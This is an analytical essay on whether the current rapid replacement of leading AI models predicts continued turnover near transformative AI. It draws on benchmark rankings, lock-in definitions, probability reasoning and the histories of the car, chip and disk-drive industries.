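# Whether today's rapid AI turnover predicts turnover near transformative AI

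## What turnover is and why its future matters

In AI development, turnover is the replacement of a leading model, developer, method or rule by another. The model at the top of the rankings now changes every few weeks. Some observers infer that early choices about AI will not become permanent, because something newer will soon replace the mistakes companies and governments make today. Others reply that this turnover depends on conditions that may end before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world.

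The question matters beyond market share because AI may come to speed up research in general. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such AI could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Continued turnover would limit how long a bad decision lasts, but if turnover stopped, whatever was in place at that moment could stay there for a very long time.

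### Frontier models and their makers

A present-day AI model is a large neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using very large amounts of data. Training and running a model both take a great deal of compute, meaning both the computing hardware and the calculation done on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

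A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without getting worse.

Only a few companies make such models, chiefly Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of them American. One closely watched ranking comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In its overall table for 16 to 22 November 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd, with models from Alibaba and Zhipu a little further down. Mohamed Ali Souissi (2026) points out in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that OpenAI does better in standardised tests than in votes of this kind. Epoch AI, a research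 group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example. People often loosely call such models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and the training software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that these releases cannot be undone. A company can release a closed model's parameters whenever it likes, but it cannot take them back once others have copies. This matters for turnover because an open-weight model remains available to anyone who wants it after a newer model overtakes it.

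### Transformative AI and lock-in

The term "transformative AI" dates from the mid-2010s. Holden Karnofsky used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to mean AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI technology can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, unaided, all the work human scientists would need to do to develop some other technology that then drives such a transition. The second is to be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. The third is to drive the transition directly, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither definition strictly implies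 the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Transformative AI is a deliberately broader concept than artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain. A system that greatly accelerated a few important sciences but was mediocre at everything else would be neither, yet it could still be transformative. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, no benchmark score marks the start of the transformative period.

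Lock-in is harder to pin down. The everyday sense is a state that nobody can leave, but that misses the case in which powerful people could change course and simply never do. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), define it by what happens to uncertainty. An important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

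- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities here are the forecasts of a hypothetical, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but for whom truly unpredictable things such as the weather are still random. The three authors' plainest example of a lock-in event is human extinction. Another is many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently infeasible. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

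On this definition, a locked-in world can still change a great deal. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls the definition the best available and gives the example of the United States and China competing to become the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but the outcome of the contest could still have narrowed what the long-run future can look like. Lock-in is a matter of degree, and MacAskill concedes that the definition sets no precise threshold, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

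Lock-in is therefore different from a lack of turnover. One company could sell the best model for twenty years while the long-run future remained undecided. New models could also keep appearing every month after some event had settled who governs their use and for what purpose.

### Four things that can turn over

People who say that AI changes fast may mean any of four replacements, and these need not happen together.

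The leading model attracts the headlines. It can change while the leading developer stays the same, because a company can release a model that surpasses its own previous one. The technical method can also change. It includes the architecture (the basic design of the network), the way of training it, and the safety training that shapes how it behaves. Parts of the method change at very different speeds. Most leading general-purpose models still use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, whereas the main source of improvement has shifted within a few years. Developers used to gain mostly by making models larger and giving them more data and compute in the first stage of training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from refining a model after that stage and from giving it more compute while it works on an answer.

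The fourth replacement concerns the people and rules that decide how AI is used: officials, company boards, statutes, contracts, a developer's own policies.

Leading models, leading developers and political leaders can change at very different rates. On 27 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which went to the top of Arena's text ranking with 1,509 points. Four days later Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it with 1,525, and on 29 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 1,528, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. In about a month, the leading model changed twice and the leading developer once, while Donald Trump remained president of the United States. A president's advisers can also outlast several leading models. David Sacks was the White House special adviser on AI in August 2025, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) still described him as the administration's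 leading technology adviser.

Which model counts as "the leading model" depends on the ranking. In the weeks when Carbon led Arena's text table, it was fourth in a table for models acting as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first in that table.

### The disputed inference

Laid out in steps, the argument from today's turnover runs as follows.

1. Newer choices in AI quickly replace older ones now.
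2. They will go on doing so when AI is close to transformative.
3. So people will be able to correct early mistakes.

The evidence for the first step usually comes from model rankings. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of model capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

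The best-known statement of something close to this argument is a post that Sacks published on X in August 2025, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. Sacks wrote that the leading models had clustered around similar scores and their makers kept leapfrogging one another, which should not be possible during a rapid take-off. He was arguing against the prediction that the leading AI would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon become a superintelligence. With five large American companies competing closely, he expected a balance of power, and he was glad that AI had so far avoided a monopoly that would put all control in one place. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) added the precedent of web search, which seemed to have well-established leaders in the early dot-com years before Google arrived.

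The technology writer Ramez Naam argues similarly in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that AI does not look like a winner-takes-all market, because the leading laboratories are neck and neck. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) disputes an older version of the argument that does not depend on leapfrogging. As he paraphrases it, sudden jumps in technology are very rare and progress spreads across many projects through trade and theft, so the front-runner will always have rivals that are only slightly weaker and can band together against it.

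These writers argue that no single developer or AI will come to dominate. Step 3 goes a little further, building on that argument to make a claim about correcting mistakes. The reasoning is that if several developers of similar strength are always competing, one developer's mistake doesn't bind the others, and any of them could produce a better model, method or policy. Sacks also added a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the argument. He wrote that the race is dynamic and "this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few players once the current investment boom ends.

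The reply is that the first step is right but the second doesn't follow from it, because the conditions that produce turnover today may end before AI becomes transformative. MacAskill makes this point about history as a whole. He argues that civilisation could settle into one lasting state even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still ends up in one slot. He then gives reasons to expect the flux to end. Rulers have always died and have never been able to fix the next generation's values, and rebellions, foreign powers and new inventions have upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove most of these sources of change, for instance through institutions that AI enforces. This argument is about societies over very long periods, so it is little help in predicting whether Google or Anthropic will lead next spring.

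For AI development in particular, people have proposed four mechanisms that could bring turnover to an end.

- The cost of training a frontier model could rise until hardly anyone can afford to challenge the leader.
- Compute could become so concentrated that the few who control it determine who is able to compete.
- AI could take over AI research, so that the developer with the best model also improves fastest and pulls away.
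- One company or state could gain a decisive advantage, either a lead large enough to dominate all rivals or, in a version that RAND has modelled, an economic lead that keeps feeding on itself until followers cannot catch up.

### Two ways to measure a lead

Whether a leader is "far ahead" depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. The clock-time lead is the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. The capability lead is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at a given moment. If one runner passes a tree ten seconds before another, the clock-time lead is ten seconds. The capability lead corresponds to the distance between them, which is 20 metres if both run at a steady two metres per second.

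If the road turns downhill at a bend, each runner speeds up to six metres per second on reaching it. Once both are past the bend, the second runner is still ten seconds behind, but the gap has grown to 60 metres. If the runners are instead 20 metres apart when a tailwind speeds both up to ten metres per second at the same instant, the gap stays at 20 metres, and the second runner now covers it in two seconds.

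People use both measures for AI, often without saying which one they mean. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models is a clock-time lead. The 39 points that separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Kimi K3 in Arena's overall table are a capability lead, insofar as votes reflect capability. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

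Kokotajlo once mixed the two up and later said so in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The original post had argued that a leading AI project could plausibly keep a lead of four months to three years while progress accelerated. The review uses a simple model in which a project advances faster the more ideas it has access to. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays the same, as with the runners at the bend. But if the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public work that its rivals can also read, most of the acceleration acts like the tailwind. The lead in ideas still grows slightly, but the lead in clock time shrinks dramatically. A reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather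 than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called the model "a bit janky".

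## How quickly leading models are replaced today

Leading models stay at the top for a median of about seven weeks, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general model capability. The leading developer changes much less often, which people who quote the seven-week figure tend not to mention.

### How the index is built

No single test works for comparing AI models over several years. Early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100% on an easy one, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. Epoch AI's solution is based on item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

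The approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one numerical scale. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how steeply scores rise as models get past that difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If C equals D, the model should score 50%. With a hypothetical slope of 0.2, a model five points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and a model ten points above it about 88%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values whose predicted scores come closest to the models' actual scores. The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

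Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that it can complete about half the time. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score on the index.

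### How long a model leads

In July 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the models released since GPT-4 in order of release and recorded a new leader whenever a model outscored all earlier ones. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The longest leads since then were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, starting in December 2024, 96 days for OpenAI's o1-mini, and 84 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of seven weeks.

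The Decoder points out that GPT-4's long lead could mean that competition was weaker in 2023, or that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out. The lead may also have been shorter than it appears, because the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, has no ECI score. If that version was better than GPT-4, then OpenAI itself ended GPT-4's lead after about eight months.

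A second estimate of how long a model leads, about 35 days, is based on Arena's user votes. Peter Smith reports it in a short news item summarising Arena's analysis of every leader since mid-2023. He says most former leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in around seven. By the time of the analysis, o1 had fallen to 56th place. Smith doesn't say how Arena calculated the 35 days, or whether they describe the whole period or only recent leaders, so the figure deserves less weight than a list with dates. It is believable, though, because the two changes of leader on Arena's text leaderboard in October 2026 ended leads of four days and about four weeks.

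Smith expects leading models to be replaced even faster, but the release dates in Epoch AI's table give little support for that. The first three leaders after GPT-4 led for 34 to 40 days each, the next three for 84 to 98, and the nine after those for 22 to 61. The time a model spends in the lead fell sharply only once, when other companies caught up with GPT-4, and has gone up and down since.

### Who replaces whom

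The table below uses the same scores and dates to show how often the leading developer changed. It groups consecutive top-scoring models from the same company and counts the days until a rival's model took the lead.

| Leading developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
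| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 (to 9 June 2026) | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

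Of the 16 models that took the lead after GPT-4, OpenAI made twelve, Anthropic two and Google two. In eight of the 16 changes of leader, one OpenAI model replaced another. Between the release of Claude 3 Opus and 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the leading model about 80% of the time, and each of Google's two leads lasted about three weeks. None of the leading models was open-weight.

The published count is 17 leaders, one more than these 16. The missing leader is probably Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It scores just above or just below GPT-5.5 Pro, depending on the version of the scores. Counting it would give Anthropic three leaders and add one more change of developer.

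The leading models have kept changing since then. In early September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on its own index. By 23 October, Epoch AI's ECI scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. In November, the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Within half a year, every model at the top was new, but all of them came from the same three companies as before.

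### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if the same few companies keep the lead, it may not be worth much when others can soon do the same things. One way to check is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Estimates range from about two to ten months.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5 came out 177 days before that date, on 9 June, so Ergo had apparently just about reached that model's level.

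The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had reached 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. By October, the best closed models had reached 171.

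Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports an average lag of four months in general capability, calculated day by day. It puts the closed models' lead at 8 ECI points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

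Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and some of its scores are based on only a few results. The measured lag for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, varies widely by index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 9.8 months behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, it scored 133, which closed models first passed in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, a lag of about three and a half months.

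The measured lag of open models also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence of this and accepts that its own figures may understate the gap. The private-benchmark figure is probably the better guide to what these models can do on unfamiliar work.

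The lag also depends on when analysts measure it. If they count up to the present day, it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was already out in August, at least eight weeks before Barry's comparison, so he would have found a shorter lag if he had measured it then.

The gap may also follow a cycle. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. At the start of each, a frontier company finds a new method and jumps ahead. Others then copy the method and close the gap. The four analysts found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Projecting that trend forward would be rash, because it rests on three points and the analysts chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. The cycle itself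 is more plausible, and it means a small gap today could widen again with the next new method.

### What the rankings leave out

In eight of the 16 changes of leader, the new leader scored less than 1.5 ECI points above the previous one, while the uncertainty interval around each leader's score was between 6 and 12 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

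The gap between the first and second models can be too small to matter to a buyer or a regulator, as it was with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the scores used for July's study of lead durations, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00. In a later table from Epoch AI, Fable 5 led again, by 162.48 to 161.71. The analysts refit the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has tested it again.

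Public rankings cover only models that the public or outside testers can use, so they omit models that companies keep for internal use and can list others months after they are announced. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led for three weeks in between. If OpenAI had released the same model in December, o1 would have led for three days instead of 98, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected partners before the general public. It has no general ECI score in the July data, although it beat GPT-5.5, which came out that April, on the cybersecurity index.

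A new leading model doesn't necessarily use a new method. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o belong to one series, and o3-pro is an enhanced version of o3. The clearest change of method in the record came in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two largest gains between successive leaders date from that time, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points and o1 then beat o1-mini by 6.2. Every later leader has also been a reasoning model, even though the leading model changed eleven times between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro.

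The claim that turnover corrects mistakes is more plausible for flaws specific to one model, which its replacement may well remove within weeks. A dozen successors could inherit a flaw that comes from a training method all the leading companies share.

The rankings clearly show the first of the four kinds of turnover, the replacement of leading models, even if they make it look somewhat faster than it is. They also show that the leading developer changes less often, and only within a group of three. They offer only indirect evidence about methods, which suggests that an important method can outlast many models. They contain nothing about the people and rules that govern AI, since benchmark scores don't change when a company rewrites its safety policy or a parliament repeals a law.

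## When a past rate of change is a guide to a later one

Leading AI models now replace one another quickly. Whether they will still do so when AI is close to transformative depends on what has been causing the turnover and how long those causes last.

### The roulette wheel

Some people doubt that anyone can predictably influence the distant future. They expect civilisation to stay in flux because it always has been. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies partly by comparing civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but still ends up in one slot. He also compares it to a ball that rolls across hilly country and keeps changing speed and direction until it settles in a valley.

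These images work because people know about friction. The ball is losing energy and nothing replaces it, so observers can be sure it will stop, even though it has been moving every time they looked. If a motor kept the wheel turning and the ball bouncing, the observations would look the same, but the ball would never settle. The analogy shows that flux can end. Whether it will end in a particular case depends on whether something slows it, as friction does, or sustains it, as a motor does.

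MacAskill expects social change to run out partly because new inventions can upset existing power structures only while there is something left to invent. This is a weak reason to expect turnover in AI models to stop soon, because he thinks AGI would first set off explosive technological progress, taking society through many developments in years or decades. If he is right, models and methods could turn over even faster for a while before they settled.

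### The case for trusting the trend

The best argument on the other side is that the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts a break in a trend. The trend is the best default while its causes persist, so they should be able to say which cause will fail and roughly when. People can always think of a reason why things are about to change, and many of those reasons turn out to be wrong or decades early.

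*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year at their peak, enough for a fifty-fold gain in ten years. Extending that trend would have worked in the 1980s and 1990s, but from 2008 to 2013 the rate was only 8% a year, which gives a doubling in ten years. Until about 2004, making transistors smaller also let them switch faster, and improvement slowed when technical problems ended that benefit. A forecaster could have anticipated the slowdown only by watching what drove the improvement, because the earlier rate gave no sign of it.

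A short record also supports only a short extrapolation, and a simple rule puts numbers on this. Suppose that turnover among leading developers has some fixed but unknown probability of continuing each year, and that every value of that probability seemed equally likely beforehand. After n years of turnover, the chance that it continues for k more years is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

The present run of changes has lasted nearly three years. Rounding that to three, an extension of Laplace's rule of succession gives turnover an 80% chance of lasting one more year, a 57% chance of lasting three more and a 29% chance of lasting ten more. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. If transformative AI did not arrive until 2045, the rule would give turnover only about a 17% chance of lasting until then.

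The calculation leaves out everything people know about causes, and a defender of the trend would say that this is what's wrong with it. If all the causes were still in place in 2035, it would be reasonable to expect turnover in 2036, however short the record was in 2026. For turnover among AI developers, the main causes seem to be these:

- Published ideas. Google described the transformer in a public paper, and its competitors built their own models on it.
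- Mobile staff. Researchers move between companies and take their know-how with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
- Rentable compute. A challenger can train a model in somebody else's data centre, as Anthropic has done with Amazon's and Google's.
- Cheap imitation. Copying a method that works costs less than finding it. A follower can also train on the answers of a rival's model, or start from an open-weight one.
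- Many funders. Technology companies, venture capital funds and governments all finance AI developers, so a challenger can survive a refusal from any one of them.

Some of these conditions could fail without ending turnover. OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's size or architecture in 2023, and Anthropic still overtook it within a year. Other conditions may be more fragile. Sacks's warning that the market could shrink after the investment boom is about funders, and if they stopped investing, renting compute would become much harder too.

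All five causes help rivals catch up, but a company can replace its own model without any of them, as OpenAI has often done. Turnover of leading models could therefore continue long after turnover of leading developers has stopped.

### What present turnover rules out

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, can show how much today's turnover should change someone's mind. Suppose three hypotheses about which company makes the leading model start out equally likely: the position is already locked in, it is open now but will freeze later, or it will never freeze.

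The next step is to estimate how probable today's turnover would be under each hypothesis. If a position is already locked in, a plausible figure is 0.1, since even a secure leader might occasionally lose first place in a noisy ranking. For the other two hypotheses it is 0.9, because both imply an open contest today. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure, then dividing each product by their sum, 0.633, gives the updated probabilities.

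| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of today's turnover if true | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already locked in | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Freezes later | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| Never freezes | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |

Turnover is strong evidence against the hypothesis that a leader is already locked in. It can't distinguish a later freeze from no freeze, because it is equally likely under both. More turnover wouldn't help. A second, independent round would lower the probability of existing lock-in to 0.6% and leave the other two hypotheses tied at just under 50%. Someone who started out thinking a later freeze was eight times as likely as no freeze would still think so.

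Waiting helps test the hypothesis of a later freeze only if the hypothesis includes a time frame. Suppose a later freeze and no freeze start out equally likely, and the freeze hypothesis includes a 20% chance that the freeze happens within two years. If turnover continues for those two years, the probabilities become roughly 45% for a later freeze and 55% for none. But people who expect a freeze often tie it to an event, such as AI taking over AI research, and turnover before that event is no evidence against them. Their position is legitimate, but they have some obligation to name earlier signs that would count as evidence.

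Such signs have to be more likely under one hypothesis than the other. For example, a fall in the number of companies able to train a frontier model might be twice as likely if a freeze is coming as if one isn't. Seeing that fall would then double the odds of a later freeze.

The example also depends on what might be locked in. If the hypotheses are about who governs AI, rapid changes at the top of a benchmark table are about equally likely under all three, so the probabilities stay at one third each. The same is true if the hypotheses are about which companies compete for the lead, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would keep overtaking one another whether or not a fourth company could join them.

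So we have to estimate the odds of a later freeze from something other than today's turnover. One possible source is the history of other industries that changed quickly when they were young.

### Dominant designs and car makers

James Utterback and William Abernathy introduced the idea of a dominant design in 1975. A dominant design is the version of a product that wins over the market, so competitors have to adopt it if they want many customers. In their account, an industry starts in a fluid phase, goes through a transitional one and ends in what *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* calls a "specific" phase, when the market has stabilised.

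In the fluid phase, companies offer very different products and change them often. *Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) describes production in this phase as flexible, labour-intensive and somewhat erratic. Then a few designs win, volumes go up and people agree on what good performance means. Companies still innovate, but they mostly refine the accepted designs, sometimes in ways that only engineers notice.

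The transformer looks like a dominant design, since most leading general-purpose models still use it. The comparison isn't exact, because training changed a great deal when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Still, the idea explains how new models can appear every month while part of the method stays the same.

A dominant design often comes with a shakeout, a steep fall in the number of producers, as happened among US car makers. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced every company that sold cars commercially in the United States from 1895 to 1966. The number of new entrants grew steadily until 1907, when 82 companies entered. The total number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and then fell almost continuously, to 9 in 1941. Extrapolating from the years up to 1907 would have missed this decline. Only 15 companies entered between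 1923 and 1966. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's cars in 1911 and over 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, those two and Chrysler together made more than 80%.

All this happened while the market for cars was growing robustly, so a lack of customers doesn't explain it. Klepper's explanation is about research. In the model, a company's average cost of making a car is

c − a·g(r) + ε.

Here c is a cost that all companies share, r is what this company spends on research, and g(r) turns that spending into savings, with diminishing returns. The factor a measures how productive the company's research is, and ε stands for bad luck, such as a shortage of capital.

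An improvement that takes $10 off the cost of each car is worth $1 million to a company making 100,000 cars and $10,000 to one making 1,000. Bigger companies therefore spend more on research, earn more per car and expand faster. As the industry's output grows, prices fall towards the shared cost c, and newcomers need ever more productive research to enter at a profit, until eventually none can. Companies keep leaving after that, starting with the latest entrants whose research is least productive.

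In Klepper's model, every company copies the best improvement for free one period after it appears. The shakeout still happens, because a large company earns more from each improvement before the others copy it. Cheap imitation is one cause of turnover in AI, but Klepper's result means we can't rely on it to keep the number of developers from falling.

Staff mobility didn't prevent the shakeout either. Of the 725 companies in Klepper's data, 145 had founders who had worked for or founded another car maker. These spin-offs tended to come from successful companies and to settle nearby. Of the 61 whose parent company was in the Detroit area, 50 set up there too, which helped concentrate the industry in that region.

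Klepper tested the model by comparing companies that entered before 1905, from 1905 to 1909, and from 1910 onwards. The three groups survived at similar rates for about seven years. After that, the earliest entrants survived best, which fits a theory in which the advantages of entering early build up over time. Theories in which a single event causes a shakeout imply instead that early entrants are safer when young but not later.

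A single event may still explain shakeouts in other industries. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the 1920s shakeout among American tyre makers to the invention of the Banbury mixer in 1916, with companies that failed to adopt new technology dropping out. The two theories imply different amounts of warning for AI. In Klepper's theory, fewer new companies enter before the total number falls much, whereas an invention could start a shakeout while new companies were still entering.

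By 1965, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had dominated the US car market for at least 35 years, and according to Kwoka (2009) they still had 50%, 26% and 14% of sales. By their centenaries in the 2000s, the shares of General Motors and Ford had halved and were still falling by about a percentage point a year, largely because of foreign competitors. But if a 35-year freeze began just before AI became transformative, it would cover the period in which people made the most important decisions.

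### Chip makers

The field narrowed even further in leading-edge chips, though the leader still changed. Thompson and Spanuth counted 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–03. By 2014–16 there were four: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and TSMC. GlobalFoundries then decided not to develop the next generation.

Thompson and Spanuth find it plausible that fixed costs caused the fall from 25 companies to four. The cost of developing a new manufacturing process and building a factory for it rose by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. The survivors could make up the difference by taking over the customers of companies that left. If the market had been split equally, each survivor's share would have grown by 14% a year, enough to cover the gap.

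That can't continue once there is nobody left to replace. The two authors projected the same trends forward and calculated that the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They presented this as proof that the trends had to change, not as a forecast, but it wasn't far off. TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). A Hoover Institution chapter from a few years ago names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make logic chips below 10 nanometres on a commercial scale.

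ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from a law and economics think tank, argues more optimistically that market shares are misleading in the chip industry because every new generation of chips gives rivals another chance to take the lead. For example, TSMC, which had invested early in the machines that print the finest circuits, pulled ahead when Intel struggled with its 10-nanometre process. On this view, profits are temporary, and the leader has to spend most of them on staying ahead.

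The leader did change, as ICLE says, but the challenger came from a small group of companies that had kept paying for every new generation, and the price of staying in that group rose each time. A leading-edge chip factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and costs $10–20 billion or more today. ICLE also notes that a company that falls one generation behind can lose customers for years. Companies continued to compete for the lead, but fewer and fewer could do so. AI has looked rather similar since 2024, with three developers trading first place.

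### Disk drives

The disk-drive industry is the best-known case of leaders repeatedly losing their position. Clayton Christensen's 1993 article *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* describes how the leading companies focused so much on new components for their most important customers that they ignored a series of new markets. Makers of smaller computers wanted compact, cheap drives, even if they stored less than the leaders' existing customers needed. New companies sold to these buyers first, improved the smaller drives, and then took over the older markets as well.

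INFORMS's *Surviving in Fast-Changing Industries* (1999) reports that all 17 companies in the industry in 1976 had failed or sold out by 1990, while another 124 had entered. Many companies also improved their components very quickly, but this had no significant effect on their chances of survival. Survival seems to have depended more on what products a company built from its components, and whom it sold them to, than on how quickly it innovated.

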